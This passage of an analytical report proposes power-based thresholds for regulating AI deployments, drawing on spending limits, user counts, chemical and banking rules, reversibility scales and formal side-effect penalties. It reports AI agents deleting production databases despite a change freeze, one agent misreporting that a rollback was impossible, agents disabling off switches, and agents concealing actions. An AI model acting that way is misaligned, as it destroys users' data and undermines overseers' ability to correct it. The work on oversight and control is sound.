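| Computing budget | Processor-hours it can use, including any it can rent for itself | Per month | Cloud quotas and bills |
| Running copies | Copies running at the same moment, including any that the system starts itself | Monthly peak | Logs of the software that starts and stops copies |
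| Actions | Tool calls that change something outside the deployment, such as payments, messages and edits | Per day | Tool-call logs |
| Users | Different people who use the deployment or receive its output | Per month | Account and visitor records |
| Connected systems | Outside systems that it can change, directly or through other programs | At one moment, with a new count after any change in access | Access matrix, network records |

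Most of these can be measured by what a deployment is allowed to do or by what it has done so far. Deployment C, the operations agent, can spend $50,000 a day but might normally spend $900. The limit is the better measure because past spending doesn't show how much the agent could spend on a day when something goes wrong. For users, however, a regulator would usually have to rely on the actual number, because few companies set a maximum.

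A daily spending limit can also fail to restrict long commitments. If C signs a five-year lease at $1,000 a day, it stays far below its limit each day but commits the company to about $1.8 million.

The number of users can badly understate reach. Deployment B, the coding agent, might have only six users, all engineers, but it can change a live service with two million customers. A faulty release would affect all of those customers, so B's reach should include the people who depend on the systems it can change. Deployment A, the chat assistant, has five million users but no spending limit and no connected systems, so no single count can replace all six.

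### Why volume matters

A system that rarely makes mistakes can still cause harm if it acts often enough. If each action has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action among *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a deployed model takes 10,000 actions a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. The chance of serious harm on any one day is about 1%. Over a year the model takes 3.65 million actions, and the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,650,000, or about 97%. If the same model took only 27 actions a day, the yearly chance would be about 1%.

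To get the yearly chance down to 1% without reducing the number of actions, the developer would have to lower the error rate to about one in 363 million. It would be very hard to show that a model was this reliable. If *n* trials produce no failures, a common statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting even the one-in-a-million figure would therefore take three million harmless trials, which is 300 days of work for this deployment, and supporting the lower rate would take more than a billion. By contrast, an operator can cut the number of actions in an afternoon and know exactly how large the cut was.

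The calculation is only as accurate as the value of *p*, which varies greatly between actions. Ten thousand calendar entries are less worrying than ten deletions from a medical database. A company that counted every action equally could also dilute its figures with trivial ones, so it should count different kinds of action separately.

### Errors that copies share

Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. An input that misleads one will often mislead the rest, and an attacker who finds a hidden instruction that works on one copy can use it on all of them.

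Suppose the 10,000 daily actions come from 1,000 copies that take ten each. The average error rate is still one in a million, so the operator should expect 3.65 harmful actions a year. But now some of them come from shared faults, and a shared fault makes every copy take one harmful action at the same time. The results depend on how many of the harmful actions have a shared cause:

| Proportion of harmful actions from shared faults | Yearly chance of at least one harmful action | Yearly chance of 1,000 at once |
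|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | Practically zero |
| One tenth | 96.3% | 0.04% |
| All | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The expected number of harmful actions is the same in every row. The chance of at least one is much lower when faults are shared, but that chance alone is a poor measure of safety because shared faults can be harder to contain. Independent errors arrive one at a time, so the operator can investigate the first and perhaps prevent the others. A shared fault may leave no time for this, and a thousand simultaneous failures could overwhelm the people who have to repair the damage. A threshold should account for how many copies could fail together, as well as how many actions they take.

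Shared errors also weaken automatic checks. Suppose an agent makes a certain serious error once in 1,000 tasks, and a reviewer misses such an error one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an error gets through once in a million tasks. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and has the same blind spot, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

### Knight Capital and limits on automated trading

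On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a simple program with very broad access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The program, an order router, divided customers' orders for shares into smaller orders and sent these to the exchanges. It handled about 1% of trading in listed American shares.

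The failure developed over several years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of the router named Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting which had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
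4. When the market opened on August 1, customers' orders switched on Power Peg on that server. Without the counter, it kept sending orders after it had filled them.

In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so Power Peg began to run on those as well.

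The router only followed fixed rules, so the kind of capability threshold that AI companies use would never have applied to it. But it could make over a thousand trades a second and commit billions of dollars, so its resources and rate of action would have stood out immediately.

Knight did have a $2 million limit on positions in the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected this limit to anything that could stop the orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight's monitoring tool relied on a person to notice problems, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, the company's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff did not generally read such messages.

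An SEC rule already required something better. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC set out in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), obliges brokers to have controls that are reasonably designed to block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. In simplified form, an order may go to the market only if

current exposure + exposure from the new order ≤ limit

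The controls must work for each customer and for the broker as a whole, and the chief executive must certify them every year. In the first enforcement action under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the company had already lost from the failure (SEC, 2013).

The rule's main weakness is that it sets no numerical limits, so each broker chooses its own. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms had set no capital thresholds or order limits. It asks firms whether they keep documents showing that their limits are reasonable.

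Rule 15c3-5 is still a useful model for AI agents because the check happens before the action and works the same way however capable the program is. It would suit C's spending well but would be harder to apply to emails or database changes, which have no common unit like the dollar and are sometimes much harder to undo than a purchase.

### Thresholds based on the number of users

A threshold based on reach already applies to an AI product. The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT had met this threshold as a search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI then had four months to comply with additional duties, such as assessing and reducing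 risks to elections, public security and users' mental health.

The condition is simple:

(sum of monthly active recipients over six months) ÷ 6 ≥ 45 million

The threshold is about 10% of the EU's population, and the European Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The Commission concluded in *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) that the threshold was well calibrated to capture services that may cause systemic harm.

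Counting users is much harder. OpenAI declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function, a fraction of its EU users. It is still unclear whether the chat function will ever be counted separately. Similarly, the Commission counted only the users of WhatsApp's Channels feature, which had 51.7 million according to PYMNTS.

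The online shop Zalando had either 83 million users or about 30 million, depending on how they were counted. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and the Act covers only the part of the site used by other sellers. The company estimated the lower figure from the value of other sellers' sales. In *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explains that the higher figure prevailed because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' goods, so the Commission was entitled to assume that all of them had.

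Garot describes other difficulties in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*. A person counts after seeing the content, even without registering or buying anything, and the minimum visit can range from 3 to 45 seconds depending on the service. Companies must avoid counting the same person twice, but may not track people to do so. They should also leave out bots where possible. AI agents will make this harder, since one person might send twenty agents to a website, each to do a real task for that person.

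The General Court held in 2025 that the Commission must set a single binding method of counting users. The Commission appealed, and *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that it had made setting the method a lower priority. Precision matters less for a threshold than for a fee proportional to the number of users, because a service with 159 million users is above the 45 million threshold under almost any method. It still matters a good deal for a service near the threshold, such as Roblox, which declared 46.6 million users.

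Zalando also argued that the law should consider what a service does rather than how many users it has. The court disagreed, though it seemed to accept that some kinds of platform are riskier than others. Zalando's objection also applies to AI, because a test based on user numbers would give more weight to ten million people who ask a chatbot for recipes than to ten thousand who let an agent manage their savings.

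The AI Act uses a lower number for a different purpose. *Annex XIII* lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model below the usual compute threshold has capabilities or an impact that call for the same duties as models above it. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that it does once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Another criterion is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

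A model available to 10,000 businesses is not automatically subject to the duties, because reach is only one of several criteria. The threshold also counts all businesses equally. A model available to 10,000 bakeries would meet the presumption, but one available to 9,000 banks and power companies would not. Businesses count once the model is available to them, so the figure does not show how many rely on it. Other criteria partly make up for this, including a model's autonomy and the tools it can access, which the European Commission advises can be decisive for models used in agents. But the Act sets no numerical thresholds for them.

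### Thresholds based on quantity and market share

Chemical safety law better avoids treating different things as if they were the same. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, sets separate limits for each type of dangerous substance. For the most acutely toxic substances, basic duties apply from 5 tonnes and stricter ones from 20 tonnes. For somewhat less toxic substances, the limits are 50 and 200 tonnes.

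Limits can differ widely even for one chemical. Basic duties start at 10 tonnes of ammonium nitrate if a manufacturer has rejected it as substandard, but only at 5,000 tonnes if it is part of certain compound fertilisers. An AI regulator could similarly set a low limit for agents that can delete records and a high one for agents that can only add them.

A site may hold several substances, each below its own limit. The directive therefore adds up the fractions, and the stricter duties apply if

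*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + *q*₃/*Q*₃ + … ≥ 1

where each *q* is the quantity of a substance on site and each *Q* is its limit. Suppose a site holds 4 tonnes of a substance with a limit of 20, along with 100 tonnes and 70 tonnes of two others with limits of 200. The sum is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.35 = 1.05, so the site is covered although it is within every separate limit. Operators do the sum three times, for dangers to health, physical dangers such as fire, and dangers to the environment.

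Tonnage is still a rough guide to danger. In *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria*, Wood (2009) calls the quantities for broad categories "highly imperfect proxies for hazard potential". Seveso II, an earlier version of the directive, covered about 8,500 sites. Wood notes that its criteria could not capture factors such as the conditions in which a plant uses a substance, so the directive covered some sites unnecessarily and left out some dangerous ones.

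Wood also explains why the EU relies mainly on broad categories. The original directive named 180 substances, which made its coverage very clear, but the list was hard to keep accurate and caused political disputes. A list of named AI tools would probably go out of date much faster, so categories such as "can move money" would last longer.

Banking regulators use shares instead of fixed quantities. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, scores the largest ones on their size, their links with other financial firms, how hard they would be to replace, their complexity and their activity across borders. Each of these five categories has a weight of 20%. With some details left out, the score is

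10,000 × Σ *weight* × (*bank's amount* ÷ *total for all banks in the sample*)

A bank with 3% of the total on every indicator would score 300. Banks that score at least 130 must hold extra capital to absorb losses, starting at 1% of their risk-weighted assets and rising with the score. At 300, the requirement is 1.5%.

Such a score could show how heavily an economy depended on one AI system, especially if it included how hard the system would be to replace. But because it measures shares, it would not change if a whole industry grew, for example if every bank doubled in size. Banks have also shrunk their balance sheets at the end of the year, when supervisors take the figures. In 2024 the committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

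### Copies are cheap and reach changes quickly

An AI operator can go from ten copies of a system to ten thousand by changing a setting and paying for the computing, and a company can turn on an agent for all its customers overnight. By contrast, a chemical company needs more tanks to store ten times as much of a chemical, and a bank usually takes years to double in size.

The Digital Services Act works too slowly for AI risk thresholds. Services publish their user numbers every six months. The shopping site Shein opened its marketplace to other sellers in the EU in June 2023, reported 108 million users in February 2024, and was designated a very large online platform two months later. The Commission presents this as an example of fast action, and it was fast for a shop. But a service that grew just after publishing its figures could take six months to report the growth, two more to be designated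 and another four to comply, a year in total.

Seveso avoids part of this delay by counting the largest quantity present *or likely to be present* at any one time. For AI, this would mean counting all the copies an operator has set its systems to allow, even if only a few are running today. A hard limit, like the one Knight lacked, would make that figure reliable. The Digital Services Act also has one duty that applies in advance, which requires very large services to assess the risks before they introduce a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

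Resources can shrink as quickly as they grow, so a company could drop below a threshold just before an inspection. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission withdraws a designation only after a service has stayed below 45 million users for a year. AI rules could use a similar delay, though a year may be too long if an operator has permanently removed an agent's access.

Spending limits carry over well from people to programs because a dollar is the same whichever spends it. The number of copies is a weak measure by itself, since one fast copy may do the work of ten slow ones. Counting actions is better, but a single call to a mailing service can send 100,000 emails, so a company would need to count messages instead of calls.

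### Splitting one deployment into several

A company could avoid a threshold on size by splitting up an agent, just as it could avoid one on permissions. If extra duties began at $50,000 a day, C's operator could replace C with five agents that could each spend $10,000 a day. Nothing else would need to change, and together the agents could do everything C could.

Seveso deals with this by counting everything under one operator's control at a location, across all the installations there. But a boundary based on ownership can miss physical connections. In September 2019, a fire in Rouen, France, burned 5,253 tonnes of chemicals at a Seveso site owned by Lubrizol and 4,252 tonnes of products at the adjoining warehouse of another company, Normandie Logistique, according to BFMTV's *Incendie de l'usine Lubrizol* (2020). At a hearing in France's lower house of parliament, the Assemblée nationale,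 the warehouse company faced questions about how long it had stored Lubrizol's products and whether stricter rules should have applied to it. The fire had crossed a boundary that affected the count, though the questions do not show that anyone had split the stock to avoid the rules.

For AI, a regulator could require companies to add together deployments that:

- belong to the same company or group of companies
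- use the same bank account, credentials or connected systems
- can start, instruct or pass work to one another
- run on the same model and receive similar inputs, so that one fault could affect them all

A spending limit must also define its period. If a daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend $50,000 just before and another $50,000 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent this. Similarly, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and add together those that they know one person made on the same day. Splitting up payments to avoid the report is a crime.

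Adding up the actions of all a company's agents can overstate the risk. A large company might have a thousand agents that each tidy one employee's calendar, and together they would take a very large number of actions. Seveso lets operators ignore a substance if they have no more than 2% of its limit and store it where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. Similarly, a company could leave a very small agent out of the total unless that agent could trigger a more powerful one.

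The Zalando judgment suggests how to treat doubtful cases. All of the company's users counted because it could not separate the two groups. If AI operators similarly had to count deployments together unless they could show that the deployments were separate, they would have a reason to keep good records.

Operators would also have a reason to make the agents independent of one another. Suppose a forged invoice fools one of C's five replacements. If the agents run on different models and have separate accounts, the loss may stop at $10,000. If all five are copies of one model and receive the same invoice, they could lose $50,000 together. Splitting reduces the danger in the first case, and a sensible rule would give the operator credit for it.

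Even a good rule for each company would miss faults that many companies share. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) observes that discussions of AI risk often focus on individual companies, although society accepts the risk from all of them together. If 400 companies each ran an agent on the same model with a limit of $40,000 a day, every one would be below a $50,000 threshold, but a single fault in the model could put $16 million a day at risk. The model's provider is best placed to add up these limits, but only if its customers report them.

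## Irreversibility: measuring whether an action can be undone

An error that affects millions of people does far less damage if someone can quickly reverse it. Whether an action can be undone is really three questions:

1. Can anyone restore the earlier state?
2. How much would that cost, and how long would it take?
3. What harm occurs in the meantime?

Suppose deployment C, the operations agent, shuts down a hospital's appointment system by mistake. An administrator restarts it two hours later at almost no cost, so the first two answers are reassuring. But a patient who missed urgent treatment in that time may never recover.

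Even the first question can be hard to answer. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

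In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, in nine seconds, and a 30-hour outage followed, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command could delete both. An auditor who checked only that backups existed would have thought the database was easy to restore. A threshold should therefore depend on whether someone has successfully tested the recovery, not on whether backups exist or the agent thinks the action can be undone.

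### A scale from rollback to permanent loss

In classical planning theory, an action is reversible if further actions can restore the starting state. *POLAR* (2026) notes that later research treats reversibility as a matter of degree. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five levels for the actions of AI agents. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Level | Condition | Example | Default rule for the agent |
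|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a file | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state without anyone's help | Editing a private file after automatically saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Booking the wrong hotel room, with a $50 cancellation fee | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
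| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Deleting a customer list that staff could rebuild from old invoices | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can restore or make up for what was lost | Emailing medical records to a stranger | Never act autonomously |

An action counts as R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the access it needs to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The rule for R4 resembles proposals to bar AI from irreversible decisions, except that a person can authorise the action.

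The levels do not measure severity, so R4 could cover both an embarrassing email and a release of toxic gas. The level can also depend on which part of the damage is considered. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season. If the original footage survives, editors could re-edit the season, which would make the loss of the edit R3, but they could not recover the months they had already spent.

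To answer the second and third questions, an auditor could record some numbers beside the level and calculate

total loss = *c* + *hr* + *L*

where *c* is the cost of restoring the earlier state, *r* is the number of hours this takes, *h* is the harm per hour until then, and *L* is whatever remains lost. If an online shop spends $500 on a two-hour repair, loses $3,000 in sales each hour and never recovers $1,000 of orders, the total is $7,500.

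### Code and chemicals

Version-control software keeps earlier versions of a program. If deployment B, the coding agent, makes a bad change and an engineer notices before the pipeline releases it, the engineer can restore the old version in about a minute. After the release, the engineer can still restore the code the same way, but doing so does not recover orders that the faulty version lost or make the customer data it exposed private again.

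A command to a chemical process can be much harder to reverse. Suppose an agent opens a valve and adds an ingredient to a tank. An operator can close the valve, but closing it won't separate what has already mixed. If the reaction gives off heat, the heat may speed up the reaction until the cooling system can't keep up, and the operator might have only minutes to act. Waghmare and Sufi place changes to the physical world at R3, though a release of toxic gas would fit their definition of R4.

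Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent made a mistake while editing a file, and someone else later edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work. A method that merged the two versions kept the later work, but when both edits changed the same line, it left the file as it was for a person to fix. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more later work an undo may put at risk.

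The same action can also belong to different levels in different settings. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text. Text in a simple box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. A label based only on a tool's name, such as "close tab", would therefore sometimes be wrong.

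People also disagree about ratings. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use, and gave R4 to 115 of them, more than half of the 203 that change anything. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were higher. Some differences came from how strictly one applies the condition about outsiders. For example, a change to a shared document may automatically notify people, and nobody can make them forget it. A regulator would have to settle such questions before two auditors could reliably give the same rating.

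### Relative reachability

Two formal measures avoid the need to list every kind of damage, by calculating how an action changes what an agent could do later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with how easily an agent can get from one state, *x*, to another, *y*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γᴺ]

Here *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to reach *y*, E is the average over chance events, and "max" means that the agent uses the best available policy. If γ is 1, *R* is the probability that the agent ever reaches *y*. If γ is less than 1, *R* is lower for states that take longer to reach.

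Relative reachability compares the current state, *s*, with a baseline state, *s′*, which represents how things would otherwise have been:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/*n*) Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum covers all *n* possible states *x*. The result is the average loss of reachability, and states that become easier to reach count as zero.

For example, suppose an agent can delete either of two files and there are no backups. There are four states, because each file may or may not exist. With both files intact and γ = 1, the agent can reach all four. Deleting one file makes two states permanently unreachable, so *d* = 2/4 = 0.5. Deleting both leaves only one reachable state, so *d* = 3/4 = 0.75.

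A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, would give the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent would then receive the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In their tests, an agent with the simpler penalty pushed a box into a corner and could not get it back out, while an agent with relative reachability took a longer route that left the box movable.

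But relative reachability, like POWER and empowerment, does not account for how much each state matters. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback. The exact calculation is also impractical for environments much more complicated than their small grid worlds, because it compares every pair of states.

### Attainable utility preservation

POWER averages how well an agent could pursue many goals. Attainable utility preservation instead measures how much a single action would change the agent's ability to pursue each one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. They then define

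penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

where *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could earn for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent tries to maximise its ordinary reward, *R*, minus a scaled version of this penalty:

adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) ÷ Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

The designer chooses λ, and a higher value makes the agent more cautious. Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete an old database, and there are three auxiliary goals:

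| Auxiliary goal | Attainable reward if it does nothing | Attainable reward if it deletes the database | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send invoices | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Answer questions about past orders | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Free up storage | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | | 6 |

The scaled penalty is 6/20 = 0.3. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, deleting the database reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2, so the agent should delete it only if doing so adds more than 0.2 to the reward from its main goal.

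The deletion makes the third goal easier to achieve, but this change still adds to the penalty. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues mention a drawback of penalizing gains, which is that the agent may also avoid desirable changes.

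In five small grid worlds, an agent using the full version of the method completed its tasks or accepted shutdown without causing the side effects being tested for. Random auxiliary goals worked surprisingly well, and as few as five were enough. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes later tests in more complex environments based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells evolve by simple rules. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the approach to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts λ during use to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

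### Choosing a baseline

Both measures compare an action with what would have happened otherwise, and each way of defining this has problems:

- **The starting state.** An agent may try to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In a simulated restaurant tested by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it, because eating is irreversible.
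- **The state if the agent had never acted.** An agent may undo its own good work. In another test, it earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and then put the vase back so that it would break as it would have without the agent.
- **The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This removes both of these incentives but can miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks several steps after the agent puts it on the belt.

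Turner and colleagues show how large the last problem can be with an example. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which is worth 1 per step. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying on forever is worth 10, so disabling the switch should have a penalty of 10. But comparing it with a single step of inaction gives a penalty of only 1, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. They solve this by comparing what would happen if the agent did nothing for several more steps after either choice.

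Inaction is not always a sensible baseline either. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash and spilling coffee in the car does not seem to matter by comparison. If an agent controls a chemical plant's cooling system, almost anything it does may look harmless compared with leaving the system alone. A regulator could use the plant's normal operating procedure as the baseline instead, but someone would have to define a baseline for each kind of deployment.

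### When reversible steps add up

An agent can take two reversible steps that together cause a permanent loss. Suppose a company has a live database and one up-to-date backup. Deleting the backup is reversible, because staff can make another copy from the live database. Deleting the live database is also reversible as long as the backup exists. If an agent deletes both, the data is permanently lost. A rule that checked each step against a fixed list of actions labelled reversible or irreversible would allow both deletions.

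Costs can accumulate in the same way. One mistaken hotel booking with a $50 cancellation fee is easy to put right, but 10,000 of them would cost $500,000. A limit on compensable actions should therefore apply to their total cost over a period.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) assigns each task as a whole a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the task's tools and is known before the agent starts. The ratio could help a company decide which tasks to delegate, but it cannot reflect the order in which the agent acts. It therefore cannot support a rule about backups, which has to depend on what the agent has already done.

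Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules of this kind. Each rule produces a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent's next action would break the rule, from four inputs:

- which agent is acting
- the path so far, meaning everything it has done on this task
- the action it proposes to take next
- a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done

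Ordinary access control usually depends only on the agent and the type of action. A rule that also depended on earlier actions could give a score of 1 to deleting the live database if the agent had already deleted the last backup. With the shared record, the same rule would work even if a different agent had deleted the backup.

The scores from several rules combine as

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

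One of Kaptein and colleagues' rules scores sending data outside the company by dividing the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the maximum possible. If the most sensitive data it has read is level 3 out of 5, an external email scores 0.6. If another rule gives the email 0.5, then *v* = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Software could allow the action when *v* is low, pause for a person's approval when it is higher, and block the action when *v* is higher still.

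This formula can also block harmless actions, because ten rules that each give a score of only 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has enough data to turn such scores into accurate probabilities. An agent could also drift towards a bad result without any step scoring high enough to be blocked, or hide many actions inside one script that the software treats as a single step. The software must check each action before it happens, because reading a log afterwards cannot prevent an irreversible action.

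Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, but Waghmare and Sufi tested a simple rule of this type on 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once an agent had read any data, the rule treated every action that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks, and the rule would have paused it in all of them. A simpler rule, which paused only actions that changed something, would have paused the harmful action in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the first rule required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the simpler one. The 11 extra attacks all involved visits to web pages, which can leak data through the address an agent requests, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of action sequence.

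### Letting the target system declare what it can undo

The Replit agent did not know whether the database could be restored, but the company that ran the database could have found out. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) propose *AgentBound*, a system that would get this information from the operator of the target system. Each website or service would publish a "site action contract" that states how risky an action is, who can see its effects and whether it is reversible.

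AgentBound would combine this contract with the agent's permissions and its owner's rules. Each of the three produces a result of permit, review or deny, and the strictest result applies. For example, an advertising agent may have permission to launch a campaign, but if its owner's rules require a review, a person must approve the launch first. If the contract described a launched campaign as impossible to cancel, the owner could also require approval for that reason. AgentBound would record each decision in a signed receipt so an auditor could later check which rules applied.

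Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results, and they acknowledge that the system is only as reliable as its contracts. A service provider that wanted more business from AI agents might exaggerate how easily it can undo their actions. It might also be unaware of effects outside its own database, for instance if a customer acts on a mistaken message before the provider can delete it.

Providers can already mark a tool as read-only or destructive under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Waghmare and Sufi compared these marks with their own draft levels and found that the marks implied a different level for 118 of 481 tools. The marks also don't show how to reverse an action, what reversing it would cost or how long it remains possible. A regulator could require providers to declare all three and to test their claims regularly.

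### How often agents take irreversible actions

The largest study of the question suggests that irreversible actions are rare. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public interface for developers. They could not read the calls themselves for privacy reasons, so they used Claude to classify each call from its context, and checked the method against internal data where possible. The main results were:

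- 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.
- 73% appeared to have some human involvement.
- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval.

The 0.8% share is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The figure for human involvement is probably too high, because Claude sometimes concluded that a person was involved when no one was. Involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. The involvement figures cover all actions, so they do not measure how often a person was involved in the irreversible ones.

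The sample leaves out agents that run on other companies' models, and nearly half of it came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to reverse. Anthropic could not always tell real actions from tests. For instance, one group of calls involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, but some or all of these may have been simulations. It also could not see what customers' other software did with a call. If B's pipeline released a change after B saved it, the call might still look like a routine edit.

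Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate calls into a single session, which is the study's most important gap for setting a threshold. An agent that deleted a backup and then the live database would appear in the sample, at most, as two unrelated deletions. The study therefore cannot measure how often reversible steps added up to an irreversible result. The data also dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have since become much more capable.

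### Time to detection

Some people might object that an action is reversible only if someone notices the problem in time. Suppose an agent introduces small errors into a company's customer records, and the company keeps backups for 30 days. If staff notice on day 10, they can restore a clean copy. If they notice on day 45, every remaining backup contains the errors. The same action would be R1 in the first case and R3 or R4 in the second.

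The objection is right about cases like this, and it is easy to include the delay in the calculation. If *d* is the number of hours before anyone notices the problem, the earlier formula becomes

total loss = *c* + *h*(*d* + *r*) + *L*

The online shop lost $7,500 when staff noticed its fault immediately. If the same fault went unnoticed for a day, the total would be $500 + $3,000 × 26 + $1,000 = $79,500, even though the repair would still take only two hours. An auditor should also compare *d* with how long recovery remains possible. If detection could take longer than that, the auditor should move the action to a higher level.

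A company could measure its detection time by deliberately introducing harmless errors and recording how long staff take to find them. This is better than treating every action as irreversible because someone might fail to notice it, which would put almost everything at R4 and make the scale useless. The slowest detections matter more than the average. If staff find 19 out of 20 errors within an hour but take two months to find the last one, 30 days of backups are not enough.

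Such tests would give a reasonable estimate for accidents. They would be less reliable for an agent that tried to hide its actions, because the delay would depend partly on how well it could conceal them. In that case, measuring irreversibility would again require testing the agent's capability.

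## Whether more capable systems end up with more access

If access always grew with capability, a power threshold would add little to a capability threshold and might only take effect later. Capability could lead to power by three routes:

1. People grant capable systems more access because such systems are more useful.
2. Capable systems obtain access that nobody meant to give them.
3. The same access achieves more when a more capable model uses it.

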